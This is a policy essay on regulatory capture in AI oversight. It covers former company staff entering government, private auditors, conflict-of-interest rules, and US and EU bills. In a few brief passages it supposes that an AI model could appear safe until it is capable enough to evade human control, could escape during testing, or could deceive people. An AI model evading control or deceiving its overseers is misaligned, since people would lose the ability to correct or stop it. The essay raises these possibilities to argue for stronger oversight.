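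Critics could call almost anything a company does capture if they treat support for a safety law as building a barrier to rivals and voluntary model testing as avoiding a law. The details of a rule are better evidence of a company's motives than its support for the rule. A company that wants protection from competitors would be expected to oppose exemptions for small firms, and one that wants to escape oversight to oppose outside checks and penalties. Anthropic proposed the exemption in SB 53, which counts against the first motive. Its record on the second is mixed, because it gave METR access but redacted most of what METR found most informative.

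### When worried people join the companies

On 9 September 2026, Christiano joined the board and safety committee of the non-profit that controls OpenAI. Axios' *OpenAI adds AI safety official to its board* (2026) noted that he had worked at the company from 2017 to 2021. He had moved from OpenAI into government and then back to a role overseeing OpenAI.

In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI nonprofit board* (2026), Christiano put the risk he was worried about, an irreversible loss of control over AI, at 4% over the next year and 15% over the next three. He didn't think the industry, including OpenAI, was on course to make the risk acceptable. He was joining the board because he thought OpenAI could reduce the risk considerably, and the committee has formal power to halt the release of a model.

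Richard Ngo, who had left OpenAI and was now independent, responded to the announcement by resigning from Constellation, a shared office for AI safety groups. Ngo wrote that the most important lesson of the past decade was that AI safety had been "so heavily captured" by the companies building advanced AI. Ngo described making excuses for behaviour that contradicted OpenAI's stated goals and being afraid of annoying the company's executives. Ngo added that when OpenAI's board tried to dismiss Altman, several senior safety researchers pushed to bring him back because they feared losing influence.

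*What just happened?* (Ngo, 2026) argues that alignment researchers did much to advance AI's abilities while working in the name of safety. Christiano, for example, did foundational work on training models from human feedback. This was meant to make models follow people's intentions, but it also made them much better products. So people who joined a company to reduce a risk may have helped to increase that risk.

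Ngo describes something close to cultural capture, though it isn't regulatory capture in the strict sense because it concerns a community of researchers rather than a policy. It is still a problem for any government that hopes its experts' concern about AI will protect them from industry influence. The researchers were extremely worried about AI, and in Ngo's account this made them easier to influence. Each thought it vital to keep a position close to the decisions, and so avoided offending the people who could take it away. An official who believes that only a few people in government understand the danger could reason in the same way.

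Ngo's evidence is personal, and Ngo admits it can't settle Christiano's motives. One reader replied that it makes sense for some people to give up speaking freely to work inside powerful institutions while others stay outside. Another found Christiano's statement stark by his earlier standards. Christiano had no OpenAI shares when he joined the government or when he joined the board. He confirmed that when he left OpenAI he signed its standard agreement, which restricted criticism of the company, though he disputed a reader's account of its legal effect. He had not discussed the agreement publicly before. Cruz's letter didn't mention it, and neither did the staff in the reported revolt, though it bore more directly on his independence than his philosophy did.

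The OpenAI Foundation said that after the move Christiano would remain an adviser to the American testing center but take no part in OpenAI matters or in any evaluation of models. This safeguard is strict, and it means the center can no longer use him for the work it hired him to do.

### The case of the chip controls

In October 2022 the Biden administration restricted sales of the most advanced AI chips to China. The policy is a good test of the first charge because it took effect and someone from the network helped design it. The Examiner quotes the news site Semafor calling Buchanan "one of the key architects" of the administration's effort.

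The policy helped American AI developers by making it harder for their Chinese competitors to get the best chips, while American chipmakers lost sales. Anthropic benefited, but in 2022 it was a small company with no product on the market, and Google and OpenAI gained at least as much. Raising the value of Moskovitz's shares would therefore have been an odd reason to choose the policy.

Buchanan and Matheny pushed for the controls from inside the White House, but so did security officials who wanted to slow China's military. The Examiner's documents don't show that Anthropic or Open Philanthropy asked for them. Anthropic's letter urging the Trump administration to keep the controls came in 2025, more than two years after the policy began, so it shows only that the company approved of them. The administration then rescinded a later Biden rule that would have extended chip limits to much of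 the world.

The government would probably have adopted similar rules without the network. Trump's first administration had already cut the Chinese company Huawei off from advanced chips, and Republican senators such as Tom Cotton and Josh Hawley support keeping the best American chips out of China. Buchanan more likely influenced the timing and the technical details, such as which chips the rules covered.

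People still dispute whether the controls served the public. By July 2026 the Chinese model Kimi K3 could beat the best American models at some tasks, so the controls had not kept China far behind, though China might have been further ahead with more chips. To show capture, a critic would have to identify a feature of the rules that hurt the public and show that it was there because of Buchanan's ties. The Examiner's documents show the ties but no such feature.

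## Does government expertise lead to stronger or weaker regulation of existential risk?

Technical details often determine whether a rule works, so the experts who write them can make a policy much stronger or weaker without changing its stated purpose. Ben Buchanan probably shaped details of this kind in the chip controls.

Expertise can strengthen regulation. Testers may notice a danger early, as UK AISI did when it measured Mythos Preview's hacking ability. Experts can also write rules that cover the danger. Many proposed rules applied only to models trained with more than a set amount of computing power. Ball (2025) points out in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* that many of these thresholds would have missed the first "reasoning" models, which were plainly at the frontier but relied on a second stage of training.

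Regulators need expertise to enforce the rules. Grantmakers at a technology foundation told Wei and colleagues that technology companies had sometimes broken old rules for ten years "because the enforcement community didn't understand what was happening". Their example was Facebook, which had let advertisers target housing advertisements by race. Expertise also matters in an emergency, when ministers may have only hours to decide whether a warning is real. They are more likely to believe testers whose earlier warnings proved right.

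Expertise can also weaken regulation, even if no expert favours a company. Officials with technical staff may let a debate focus on technical details, which companies know best. They may put off a decision until their experts have run more tests. If the government has a respected testing office, officials may also feel that they have dealt with the problem and don't need a law.

### Do technical staff make rules too mild?

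A former congressional staffer told Wei and colleagues that more technical expertise in congressional offices sometimes makes it "less likely that they will do the most extreme" forms of regulation. The remark has two possible interpretations.

One possible explanation for why technical staff might favour milder rules is that they have better judgement. Suppose a bill would ban any AI system that writes computer code without a person approving each line. A technical adviser would know that the ban would outlaw many ordinary products and do little about the most dangerous models, and would suggest a narrower rule. Wei and colleagues accept that milder rules are sometimes better and that technical discussion can improve rules.

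The other is that technical staff soften rules whether or not the rules are good. They may dismiss a workable limit on training as naive because nobody they know in the industry works that way. The same staffer described a hearing at which former senior officials who had worked on preventing cybercrime represented a cryptocurrency exchange. They gave Congress useful information mixed with points that suited the company. An office without an expert would struggle to separate the two, but so might an expert who shared the company's outlook.

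If technical staff only corrected mistakes, they would sometimes find that a draft was too weak and make it stricter. FAA specialists tried to do this with the 737 MAX. The staffer mentioned only changes that made drafts milder, which is slight evidence for the second interpretation. But this was one person's impression, and nobody seems to have compared bills from offices with and without technical staff.

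A habit of avoiding extremes could be a serious problem for existential risk. If Paul Christiano is right that there is a 15% chance of losing control of AI within three years, a strict limit on training might be a proportionate response, and an adviser who always preferred the moderate option would give bad advice.

### Waiting for evidence

Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025) argue in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* that demanding too much evidence before regulating can prevent governments from getting that evidence. They distinguish substantive rules, which limit what developers can do with AI, from process rules, which limit how they do it. In the food industry, banning an ingredient is a substantive rule, while requiring nutrition labels is a process rule. Limited knowledge of AI can be a good reason to delay a substantive rule, but it is a reason to adopt process rules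 sooner. Mistakenly requiring a company to register a harmless model just creates some extra paperwork.

They also point out that the tobacco and fossil fuel industries used calls for more evidence to delay regulation. In 1965 a cancer doctor told Congress not to act on smoking without "reasonably positive evidence". In 2024 members of Congress who opposed California's AI safety bill, SB 1047, complained about its emphasis on "hypothetical risks". People also ask for evidence when it really is missing, so the resemblance doesn't show that the members of Congress were insincere or wrong.

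A better reason for suspicion is that many of the experts who assess the evidence have a stake in the result. When 17 researchers called for a high standard of evidence before governments made major commitments on AI policy, five, including Meta's vice-president of AI research, had company affiliations that their article didn't list. Casper and colleagues therefore assume that expertise is necessary but that the existing experts have a skewed view of the risks. They want the law to require companies to produce documents outsiders can check.

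Waiting is especially dangerous when a system can work well for a long time before it fails. The space shuttle Challenger flew successfully nine times before it exploded in 1986, and Casper and colleagues say those successes contributed to engineers neglecting safety warnings. An AI system might likewise seem safe until it became capable enough to evade human control.

Casper and colleagues also listed 15 measures that would help governments learn about AI risks, and checked which of them seven jurisdictions had adopted by February 2025. Britain and the United States had each set up a government AI institute, the first measure on the list, but had put none of the other 14 into force. The EU had adopted nine fully and five partly. California has since passed SB 53, but Congress has passed nothing comparable.

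This fits the worry that governments use testing as a substitute for law, but it doesn't show that the institutes prevented legislation. A government that didn't want to regulate might have set up an institute as a compromise, and might otherwise have done nothing. The EU has both an office of AI specialists and binding rules, so having one doesn't rule out the other.

Winter and Bullock's *Radical Optionality* argues that governments should hire experts, gather information and test models now, but avoid heavy regulation until it is clearly needed. It stresses that a government can't build this capacity quickly. Deciding when the need has become clear is difficult, because experts can nearly always think of another useful test.

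A government could reduce this problem by deciding in advance which findings would trigger which rules. The Institute for Progress report *How Should the US Prepare for Increasingly Automated AI R&D?* (Fist, Khan and colleagues, 2026) calls for "if-then" rules that would apply only if companies automated much of their research and this created serious risks. It came out a month after more than 1,300 employees of frontier AI companies asked the US government to build the capacity to "pace" automated AI research. If-then rules make it harder to keep postponing a decision, but someone still has to judge whether the "if" has happened. METR could not have questioned whether Anthropic had crossed its own early-warning threshold if the company had not given it access.

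### Could regulation increase existential risk?

*AI Regulation is Unsafe* (Tabarrok, April 2024) argues that even people who fear an AI catastrophe should not want governments to have more control over AI. In Tabarrok's view, most of the people a catastrophe would harm are foreigners or future generations, who cannot vote in the next election, and politicians gain more from military strength and from protecting organised groups. Tabarrok's example is nuclear technology, where governments restricted civilian use while building enormous arsenals.

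Tabarrok also warned that a successful safety campaign can backfire. In the 1970s, American environmentalists won strict laws requiring reviews of construction projects. These laws now delay solar and wind farms, while oil and gas projects have exemptions. Many AI safety proposals would likewise require companies to get permits.

One reader asked why we should then trust companies, since they care about the next quarter's profits. Tabarrok replied that a firm's value today depends on its expected future, so its owners have a reason to protect that future, just as a retiring farmer looks after the soil because ruined land would sell for less. This argument is much weaker for extinction, because a company can't lose more than it is worth, while the harm from an AI catastrophe would fall on everyone.

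Some later events fit Tabarrok's account, such as the US government's dispute with Anthropic over autonomous weapons. But the EU and California have both passed laws on catastrophic risk, which governments that cared only about the next election would have had little reason to pass.

Daniel Kokotajlo, who had recently left OpenAI, replied that supporters of regulation already knew it often went wrong but thought that having none would be worse. Richard Ngo, who still worked there, doubted that those supporters had thought much about how regulatory capture could increase existential risk. Ngo feared that strong regulation might lead to a totalitarian government, or put AI in the hands of officials who were worse than companies at making it safe. Another commenter said that nearly all the AI policy people they knew had considered such dangers. Ngo answered that considering them wasn't the same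 as writing papers about them or analysing them in talks.

Kokotajlo said he had often discussed regulatory capture with Ngo and had called it the most likely outcome. He compared regulation to surgery on a patient who would probably die without it. The comparison works only if regulation is more likely to help than to harm, which Ngo questioned.

Kokotajlo thought that companies could easily capture rules based on testing models and fixing the problems found. The result might be a pause that spared the large companies that most needed to stop, and he said that disillusionment about this was part of why he had left OpenAI. He liked the idea of a general pause partly because it was "Harder to get regulatory-captured than something more nuanced," but he thought companies were too powerful for one to happen. At a minimum, he wanted them to tell the public what their internal systems could do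 and why they believed those systems had the intended goals and limits, so that everyone could at least see if the reasons were bad.

His later proposal is more complicated than a general pause. In July 2026 the AI Futures Project, the non-profit he leads, published a plan to delay superintelligence until 2040. According to Axios' *First look* (2026), the plan would slow research, force AI companies to be more open, and spread power among more companies and countries. Semafor describes it as a temporary pause in frontier research agreed between the United States and China. *Total research transparency would be nice*, a review of the plan, says the parties would decide on rules by letting each other see all their AI research.

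This would take a large number of experts, but they wouldn't need to be impartial. A Chinese reviewer would have little reason to overlook a dangerous project at an American company, and vice versa. That protection is useful if Ngo is right that AI companies have captured much of the AI safety community, because a shared concern about extinction would then not be enough to keep reviewers independent.

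### A fixed limit or a decision on each model

Kokotajlo's claim about pauses raises the broader question of how much judgement a rule should leave to officials. A simple rule would require companies to get permission before training a model with more than a fixed amount of computing power, while a discretionary rule would let a company release a model if officials accepted its argument that the model was safe.

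| | Fixed limit on training | Decision on each release |
|---|---|---|
| Where government needs experts | Mainly in setting and updating the limit | In judging every model |
| What companies can try to influence | The limit, the exemptions and what counts as training | The choice of tests and how officials read the results |
| If officials are too lenient | Companies can legally train dangerous models below the limit | A dangerous model gets official approval |
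| If officials are too strict | The public loses the benefits of many safe models | Some safe models arrive late or never |

Companies can try to weaken a simple rule. A researcher at an EU think tank told Wei and colleagues that companies had tried to raise the computing threshold in the EU's AI Act so that fewer models would count as advanced. But the threshold is a number in a public law, so critics could see what the companies wanted and argue against it. If an official decides in private that an ambiguous test result is not a concern, there may be no public change for critics to challenge.

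A fixed limit also goes out of date. Ball estimates that AI algorithms become about 400% more efficient each year. If this means a fivefold improvement a year, a model that takes 10²⁶ calculations to train today would take 4 × 10²⁴ in two years, so a company could reach today's forbidden level of ability with 4% of the permitted computing power. Ball also points out the opposite problem, that a fixed limit will gradually cover smaller companies whose models are no longer at the frontier. The government would therefore need experts to keep revising the limit, and companies could lobby over every revision.

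*Ninety-five theses on AI* argues that discretion is especially valuable when events are uncertain and move fast, as they do in AI. That is a good argument if officials are competent and independent. But Casper and colleagues note that until agencies can evaluate AI risks well, thresholds based on cost or computing power may be the only workable option. A government with few experts may therefore be better off with a crude threshold than with the power to judge each model.

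Discretion is riskier when a single mistake could be enough to cause an existential catastrophe, because officials then have to be right every time. Suppose companies propose to release ten dangerous models over several years, and officials have a 95% chance of stopping each one. The chance that they stop all ten is about 60% (0.95¹⁰). If they have an 80% chance with each model, the chance of stopping all ten falls to about 11%. This assumes that their mistakes are unrelated. If the mistakes came from a shared blind spot, officials would be more likely to stop all ten, but also more likely to miss several.

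A strict limit would also have serious downsides. Matthew Barnett, commenting on Tabarrok's post, pointed out that about 0.7% of people die each year. If advanced AI would prevent nearly all of those deaths, a one-year pause would have to reduce the risk of catastrophe by more than 0.7 percentage points to be worthwhile for people alive today. Kokotajlo accepted this threshold for people who mostly care about the present generation. He thought a one-year pause at the right moment would improve the odds by at least ten percentage points, while Barnett doubted that a pause would help much with safety. The 0.7% figure is very favorable to AI, since even an excellent medical technology would take years to reach most patients.

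The words "without permission" also matter, because if companies can get permission by persuading officials that a training run is safe, the simple rule becomes a discretionary one applied at an earlier stage. Acting at that stage still helps prevent loss of control, since a model could escape during testing, before its release. But the best-connected companies might be the most likely to get permission, which would produce the selective pause that Kokotajlo feared. A fixed limit therefore protects against capture only if exceptions are rare and public.

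### Licensed private overseers

Ball thinks a central regulator would find it hard not to defer to AI companies, because they know so much more about their systems. He also worries about lawyers, teachers, healthcare firms and media companies. All of them could lose business to AI, and a single regulator would give them one place to lobby for rules that hold it back.

He proposes instead that a government commission license several private bodies to oversee AI developers. A developer could choose one of these bodies, which would set safety standards and audit the developer every year. In return, nobody could sue the developer for harm that its customers caused by misusing its models, unless the developer had been reckless, deceitful or grossly negligent. To discourage developers from choosing the most lenient body, the commission could revoke the licence of any body that did its job negligently.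 All the developers it oversaw would then lose their legal protection.

Ball assumes that private bodies can use expertise better than a government can. He accepts that by most accounts the American and British testing institutes had hired able people, but argues that governments are slow to adopt new technology, that Congress underfunds agencies, and that companies are unwilling to share secrets with officials who might use them against the company. CAISI's small budget supports his point about funding.

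But private overseers could be captured too. Ball expects some of their staff to come from frontier AI companies, so he suggests making them sell their shares, keeping recent company employees off the overseers' boards, and limiting the proportion of staff with industry experience. The overseers would also compete for companies, which could switch to a rival. Some analysts at credit-rating agencies, which are also private, favoured future employers. Ball notes that philanthropists could help fund private oversight, but this could give a few foundations influence over it. The commission would also need its own experts to tell whether an overseer had been negligent.

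The proposal is weaker for existential risk than for smaller harms. Ball's example of the commission revoking a licence begins with a model that has already caused major harm. Regular audits might reveal a bad overseer sooner, but only if the auditors understood the danger. Companies would remain liable if one of their own models escaped from testing and hurt people, which gives them a reason to prevent it. But liability does little to deter companies from risking a disaster after which nobody could sue.

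Ball has also changed his view of AI laws. According to Wiblin, who interviewed him for a podcast, Ball opposed SB 1047 in 2024 but supported its successor, SB 53, a year later because the new reasoning models had impressed him. He still worried that early rules would create institutions captured by AI interests. SB 53 mainly requires companies to disclose information, much like the process rules that Casper and colleagues favour and the reporting that Kokotajlo wanted as a minimum. All of them could support such rules because disclosure lets outsiders check a company's claims, so the public doesn't have to rely on one group of experts.

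### Is knowledge the main shortage?

Some AI safety campaigners think governments already know enough to act and lack only the political will. They say many officials have never had a serious conversation about extinction risk, and that funders should pay for more advocacy and less research. Some of these campaigners run organisations that would benefit from such a shift in funding, but that doesn't make them wrong. Their position assumes that existing experts have worked out some useful rules. If that is right, hiring more experts would not solve the main problem.

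There is good evidence for this view. Casper and colleagues note that some of the most burdensome measures they recommend, such as risk assessments, are ones that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind had already publicly committed to. Legislators therefore can't say nobody knows how to carry them out. Japan's nuclear regulator, too, failed to act on a tsunami risk it already knew about.

But political will without expertise can produce bad decisions. When the US government took two of Anthropic's models off the market in June 2026, its own testers seem to have had little part in the decision. The Institute for Progress worries that a public backlash against AI could lead to poorly reasoned measures, such as broad bans on new data centres.

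Expertise can also create political will by making a danger easier to understand, as UK AISI's tests did for AI hacking. This is harder for loss of control, because a model may show no clear sign of the problem until it can cause serious harm. More testers would help little with a rule that legislators already understand but don't want to pass, but they could help much more with a rule about loss of control, because legislators can't make a rule depend on a test that nobody has built.

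## Which safeguards let a government use company experts without being captured?

A government that wants a test for loss of control will probably have to hire some people from the companies whose models it would judge. *The White House Wants to Vet AI Models* (Hatheway, 2026) reports that nearly 70% of new AI PhDs go straight into the private sector. The government's hiring conditions will affect who accepts a job and which ties to their former employers they keep.

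Wei and colleagues include greater government expertise among their remedies for capture. They think government and civil society urgently need more money and talent, and that fully funding NIST, CAISI's parent agency, would reduce reliance on industry. They also recommend stricter enforcement of limits on the jobs officials can take after leaving government, ethics offices that understand AI companies, better pay for regulators, and independent funding for universities, think tanks and auditors. They call these ideas preliminary and warn that limiting movement between industry and government can deprive agencies of people they need.

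Many of their interviewees thought that no targeted measure would do much about cultural capture. Most of the usual safeguards deal with money or jobs, so they don't change an official's outlook.

| Safeguard | What it blocks | Main cost | Effect on cultural capture |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selling shares | Profit from one's own decisions | Some candidates refuse the job | None |
| Standing aside from a former employer's cases | Favours to that company | The office loses inside knowledge where it is most useful | Very little |
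| Waiting period before office | Fresh loyalties | Knowledge goes out of date | Some, as ties fade |
| Waiting period after office | Leniency in return for a job | Fewer people apply | None |
| Disclosure of funders | Hidden sponsors | Paperwork and loss of privacy | None on the official, though others can allow for bias |
| Higher pay | Dependence on a later industry job | Public money | None |
| Public money in place of outside salaries | Sponsors choosing who serves | Public money | Little, if the same people get the jobs |
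| Publication of findings | Quietly softening a result | Possible help to attackers or rivals | Some, because outsiders can challenge assumptions |
| Formal role for public-interest groups | Private deals between office and company | Delay, leaks and the groups' own agendas | Probably the most |

Higher salaries have a limited effect on bribery. In Laffont and Tirole's model, officials stay honest only if they earn sufficiently more by handing over proof than by keeping quiet, and a higher salary raises both amounts equally. Higher salaries do give officials more to lose if they are caught, and make the job easier to fill.

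### A researcher with $4 million of unvested stock

Suppose the Commerce Department offers Dana, a researcher at a frontier AI company, the job of chief government evaluator. She owns $1 million of the company's shares. Another $4 million is unvested, which means she will receive it in instalments over the next four years if she stays at the company. The government job pays $200,000 a year.

The main conflict-of-interest law, section 208 of the federal criminal code, forbids officials to work on a matter that would directly and predictably affect their own finances, or those of a spouse or minor child. Small holdings in listed companies are exempt, but Dana's are far too large. She could keep her shares and stay away from anything that affected the company, but then she would be little use as chief evaluator, so she has to sell. If the government certifies the sale in advance, she can postpone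 capital gains tax by putting the money into Treasury bonds or diversified funds. If the company isn't listed, she may also need its help to find a buyer.

The unvested shares are a bigger problem, because she doesn't own them yet and so can't sell them. Her contract with the company, not the law, normally cancels them when she resigns, but she has a few ways to avoid the loss.

The company might put her on leave and let the shares keep vesting. She would still have a large stake in its success, so section 208 would bar her from much of her job. The arrangement might also break a separate law that forbids outsiders to supplement an official's salary.

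Or the company might give her the $4 million before she starts. The Supreme Court ruled in 1990 that the ban on outside pay did not cover money Boeing had given executives before they joined the government. But federal ethics rules normally require an official who gets such a special payment to stay out of cases involving the former employer for two years, unless the payment comes from an established company programme. Some Wall Street banks have had programmes that let employees keep their unvested shares when they leave for government, and critics have called these a reward for taking public office.

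The last possibility is a waiver, which the official who appoints Dana can grant after deciding that her stake is not substantial enough to be likely to affect her integrity in the job. The official would find it hard to say this honestly about a stake worth 20 years of her government salary, but David Sacks received two such waivers.

Without any of these, Dana loses $4 million by accepting. Raising the salary to $290,000, roughly the ceiling in one current bill, would give her an extra $360,000 over four years, or 9% of her loss. She will probably refuse unless she is already rich, expects to earn the money back later, or cares a lot about the work. A colleague with the same opinions whose $4 million had already vested could sell the shares, keep the money and start next month. The rules therefore exclude people partly by their vesting schedules, which have little to do with how impartial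 they would be.

If Dana accepts and sells everything, she must generally avoid specific cases involving her old company for one year, unless an ethics official allows her to take part. Joe Biden made his appointees promise to do this for two years, but Donald Trump revoked that pledge on his first day back in office. Even the one-year rule would have required Collin Burns to get permission to run CAISI's tests of Anthropic's models in June 2026, or to leave them to a deputy.

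The rules would not change how Dana thinks, and they also leave gaps. The one-year rule covers only cases with named parties, so from her first day she could help set a testing standard for the whole industry, including her old employer. After a year, she could judge a model that her former teammates built. The financial disclosure form covers continuing payments and any agreement to return to a job, but not a promise never to criticise the company, like the one Paul Christiano signed with OpenAI.

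The rules also let Dana rejoin the company the day after she leaves government and advise it in private. A former official can never represent a company to the government on a specific case she worked on, and senior officials can't lobby their old agency for a year after leaving. But the favour that worries economists most, a good job in a few years' time, is legal as long as nobody promises it in exchange for a decision.

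Stricter waiting periods would make that favour less valuable, but they would also put off some candidates, who, as Von Knebel notes, won't accept limits on their later careers. Even the mild American rule appears to affect behaviour. It applies only above a certain salary, and Kalmenovitz, Vij and Xiao, in their working paper *Closing the Revolving Door*, found an unusual number of federal salaries just below that level. They estimated that about a third of regulators in the agencies with the strongest links to well-paid industries gave up some pay to stay under it. This suggests that officials value quick access to industry jobs, and that a badly designed rule encourages them to avoid promotion.

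### Inspectors who live near the plant

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) has long had a system for limiting friendships between its inspectors and the people they inspect. It stations inspectors full time at each operating nuclear plant, where they can go almost anywhere without notice. They may not own shares in the power companies, and they normally have to move to another site within seven years. These moves mean that families have to relocate and each new inspector has to learn an unfamiliar plant.

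There is little direct evidence that rotating inspectors makes them stricter, and a well-known failure at the Davis-Besse nuclear plant in Ohio shows the limits of the practice. In 2002, workers there found that leaking acid had eaten through about six inches of steel in the reactor's lid, leaving only a thin metal lining. Inspectors had been stationed at the plant for years. In late 2001, staff at NRC headquarters had drafted an order to shut the plant for an inspection by the end of December, but they let it run until February. The agency's inspector general concluded that they did so largely to spare the owner the cost of an early shutdown. Rotating the inspectors at the plant could not have helped, because the decision was made at headquarters.

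Bank supervision offers better evidence for a related idea, rotating whole agencies. Federal and state supervisors take turns examining many American banks on a fixed timetable. Agarwal, Lucca and colleagues compared the two in *Inconsistent Regulators* (2014) and found that federal supervisors downgraded the same banks almost twice as often as state supervisors did. This difference would have been hidden if only state supervisors had examined the banks. CAISI and UK AISI could likewise take turns leading the examination of each company. A persistent gap between their findings would be a warning sign and might reveal an attitude shared across a whole office, but the comparison would miss an attitude that both offices had absorbed from the same companies.

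The EU keeps some of its experts outside government. Its AI Act provides for a scientific panel of up to 60 members to advise the officials who enforce the rules on general-purpose models. Members must be independent of every AI provider, may not take instructions from anyone, and must publish a declaration of their interests. They can also send the European Commission a formal alert about a dangerous model, so they can raise concerns that officials would prefer to ignore. The Act does not expressly exclude former employees of AI companies, who would bring inside knowledge but may also bring some of the industry's attitudes.

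It is too early to say whether this works, because the Commission's powers to enforce those rules were due to begin only in August 2026. The independence rule is meant to prevent the kind of industry influence reported in the EU's earlier expert group on AI ethics. According to von Knebel, only four of the group's 52 members were ethicists, and one participant complained of "extreme industrial weight". The group's guidelines left out proposed red lines on autonomous weapons and surveillance of citizens.

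### Who chooses the auditor?

American proposals increasingly rely on private auditors. In September 2026 the leaders of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI signed a voluntary accord with Trump that included internal and external safety auditors, according to the Associated Press's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI's worst harms* (2026). Trump has encouraged what he calls "self-policing". Hashim, Irwin and Ford report in *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026) that the White House has given developers until 31 December to hire the external auditors.

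If companies hire the auditors, they choose them and presumably pay them. Reuters reported that minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are due only at the end of January, a month after the auditors should be in place. The accord, as reported, does not require a company to choose an auditor that, like METR, takes no payment from it.

In the Indian state of Gujarat, factories hired and paid private auditors to measure their pollution, and the auditors often reported readings just below the legal limit when the true figures were above it. For *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (2013), Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues worked with the state regulator to change this system for about half of 473 factories. The regulator assigned auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a central fund, and had someone else repeat some of their measurements. These auditors were about 80%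 less likely to report falsely that a factory met the limit, and the factories went on to pollute less. The researchers made the changes at the same time, so nobody can say how much each one contributed. It is also easier to check an auditor's measurement of chimney smoke than a judgement about whether an AI model might deceive people.

CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers* reports that the draft bill would let companies pay their evaluators as long as the payment did not depend on the result. That would stop a company from paying more for a favorable report, but an evaluator might still be lenient in the hope of another contract. Suppose an auditor earns $3 million a year from a client, and a harsh report makes the client 30 percentage points more likely to go elsewhere. The harsh report then costs the auditor an expected $900,000 a year, even though the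 fee for the audit itself was fixed.

### The bills before Congress

The most detailed rules on auditors are in a discussion draft from June. The *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (Obernolte and Trahan, 2026) would require any frontier developer with annual revenue above $500 million to retain an auditor licensed by CAISI. To get a licence, an auditor would have to show that it was independent of the AI industry and disclose its funding sources. It would see the developer's unredacted records and tell CAISI about any important limits on its access, and CAISI could demand the full audit. Liam Byrne's parliamentary committee in Britain had no comparable power when it asked for METR's report on Anthropic.

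But the developer would still choose its auditor. Office of Rep. Lori Trahan (2026) defends using private organisations, arguing that they are more agile than a federal regulator. Andrew Freedman, the head of Fathom, a group that supports this approach, praised a later version of the bill in a statement published by Capitol Releases. He called for "a competitive market of independent verifiers" that are accountable for real-world outcomes. Competition could make auditors better, but like Ball's private overseers, they would be competing for business from the companies they audit.

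The June draft also makes auditors less accountable than Freedman's description suggests. If a catastrophe followed a bad audit, victims could sue the auditor only for death or serious injury caused by its wilful misconduct, though CAISI could still revoke the auditor's licence. The standard for a developer's precautions is also vague, because they are acceptable if they ensure that a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. An auditor who shared the industry's optimism about those benefits could sincerely approve almost any precautions.

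The draft's best protection against this is expertise inside government. The Cato Institute describes giving the government its own technical experts to check the audits as one of the draft's two main mechanisms. CAISI would get $100 million a year for three years, more than six times its 2026 funding, and could pay specialists up to the vice-president's official salary rate. Obernolte and Trahan add no conflict-of-interest rule for these specialists, so only the general law would apply to someone like Dana.

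The act's safeguards are stricter for people paid by someone else. An agency would have to certify that a fellow, contractor or consultant from outside the federal workforce would not perform "an inherently governmental function" before that person did AI work for it under the act. The agency's inspector general would report every year on who was paying such people. These requirements would address Ted Cruz's complaint about secret staff loans, but they would not cover fellows in congressional offices.

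CAISI could also charge developers and auditors fees, as the NRC does to recover most of its budget from the businesses it licenses. Industry funding is less dangerous when a company can't choose its inspector. But von Knebel notes that since drug companies began paying for much of the government's review of new medicines, approvals have become faster and more drugs have later been withdrawn for safety reasons.

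The draft never became law, and its sponsors turned to narrower bills. The AI Security and Innovation Act would write CAISI into law and raise its funding to $20 million, the most that House budget rules allowed. Transformer reports that the bill would also order a study of moving CAISI out of NIST. These measures would mainly protect CAISI from politicians, and none concerns where its staff come from.

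The Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte's *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026) announced a successor to the June draft on 23 July. Trahan outlined a revised version on 19 November, without Obernolte as a formal sponsor. A week later the bill had no text, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill Into House Democratic* (2026), so its rules on auditors' independence were not yet settled. Hashim and colleagues say the revised version relies on independent verification organisations and sets no binding federal safety standards.

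Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act also relies on such organisations, but it would require government approval before a company could release an advanced model. In *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands*, Schiff (2026) had called for "truly independent monitors" inside the companies. When approval depends on an audit, a favourable report is much more valuable to the company, so it matters even more who picks the auditor.

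The SAFE AI Act, announced in November in *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, 2026), would avoid that problem by putting government evaluators inside the companies. They would test models before the companies used them, even internally, which is early enough to help guard against loss of control. The companies could not choose or dismiss the evaluators.

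These evaluators would, however, be more exposed to cultural capture than almost any other officials. They would spend their days among talented people working on exciting technology, and some would have worked there before. The NRC's rules on share ownership and rotation are an obvious model, but Hashim and colleagues mention no such rules in their account of the bill. Evaluators would probably need to rotate much more often than every seven years, which in AI spans several generations of models. Most of the bill's measures would take 18 months to start, a long time in AI, but the government would need much of that time to recruit evaluators and settle their conflicts of interest.

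### A third party at the table

In *Responsive Regulation* (1992), the legal scholar Ian Ayres and the criminologist John Braithwaite proposed tripartism, a remedy that does not depend on finding impartial officials. A public-interest group gets all the information the regulator has, a seat in the regulator's negotiations with the company, and the same right as the regulator to take the company to court. A company that has won over the regulator then gains much less, because the group can expose the deal or sue.

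This is one of the few safeguards that might work against cultural capture. An official who has come to think like the company won't notice anything wrong with a lenient decision, but someone from outside the industry may. Wei and colleagues also recommend giving people outside industry more access to policymaking. One of their interviewees, a policy executive at a think tank, thought this mattered most before anyone had drafted a law, when powerful companies can influence how officials see the problem.

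The Great American AI Act adopts part of the idea but gives the role to state attorneys general instead of campaigners. Those who signed up would receive the audit reports and could sue developers, but they would not take part in CAISI's discussions with companies. Everyone else would see much less, because the draft exempts the audits from freedom-of-information requests. It also bars governments from using information a company shares with CAISI to regulate the activity that information concerns. That might encourage companies to be frank, but it could leave officials aware of a danger and unable to act on it.

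Representative Pramila Jayapal's proposal for federal AI charters would put a union representative, a public-interest advocate and a technical safety specialist on each company's board, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Pramila Jayapal Pitches Bank-Style Federal Charters for AI Companies* (2026). These board members would learn a good deal about the company but would have no part in the regulator's decisions.

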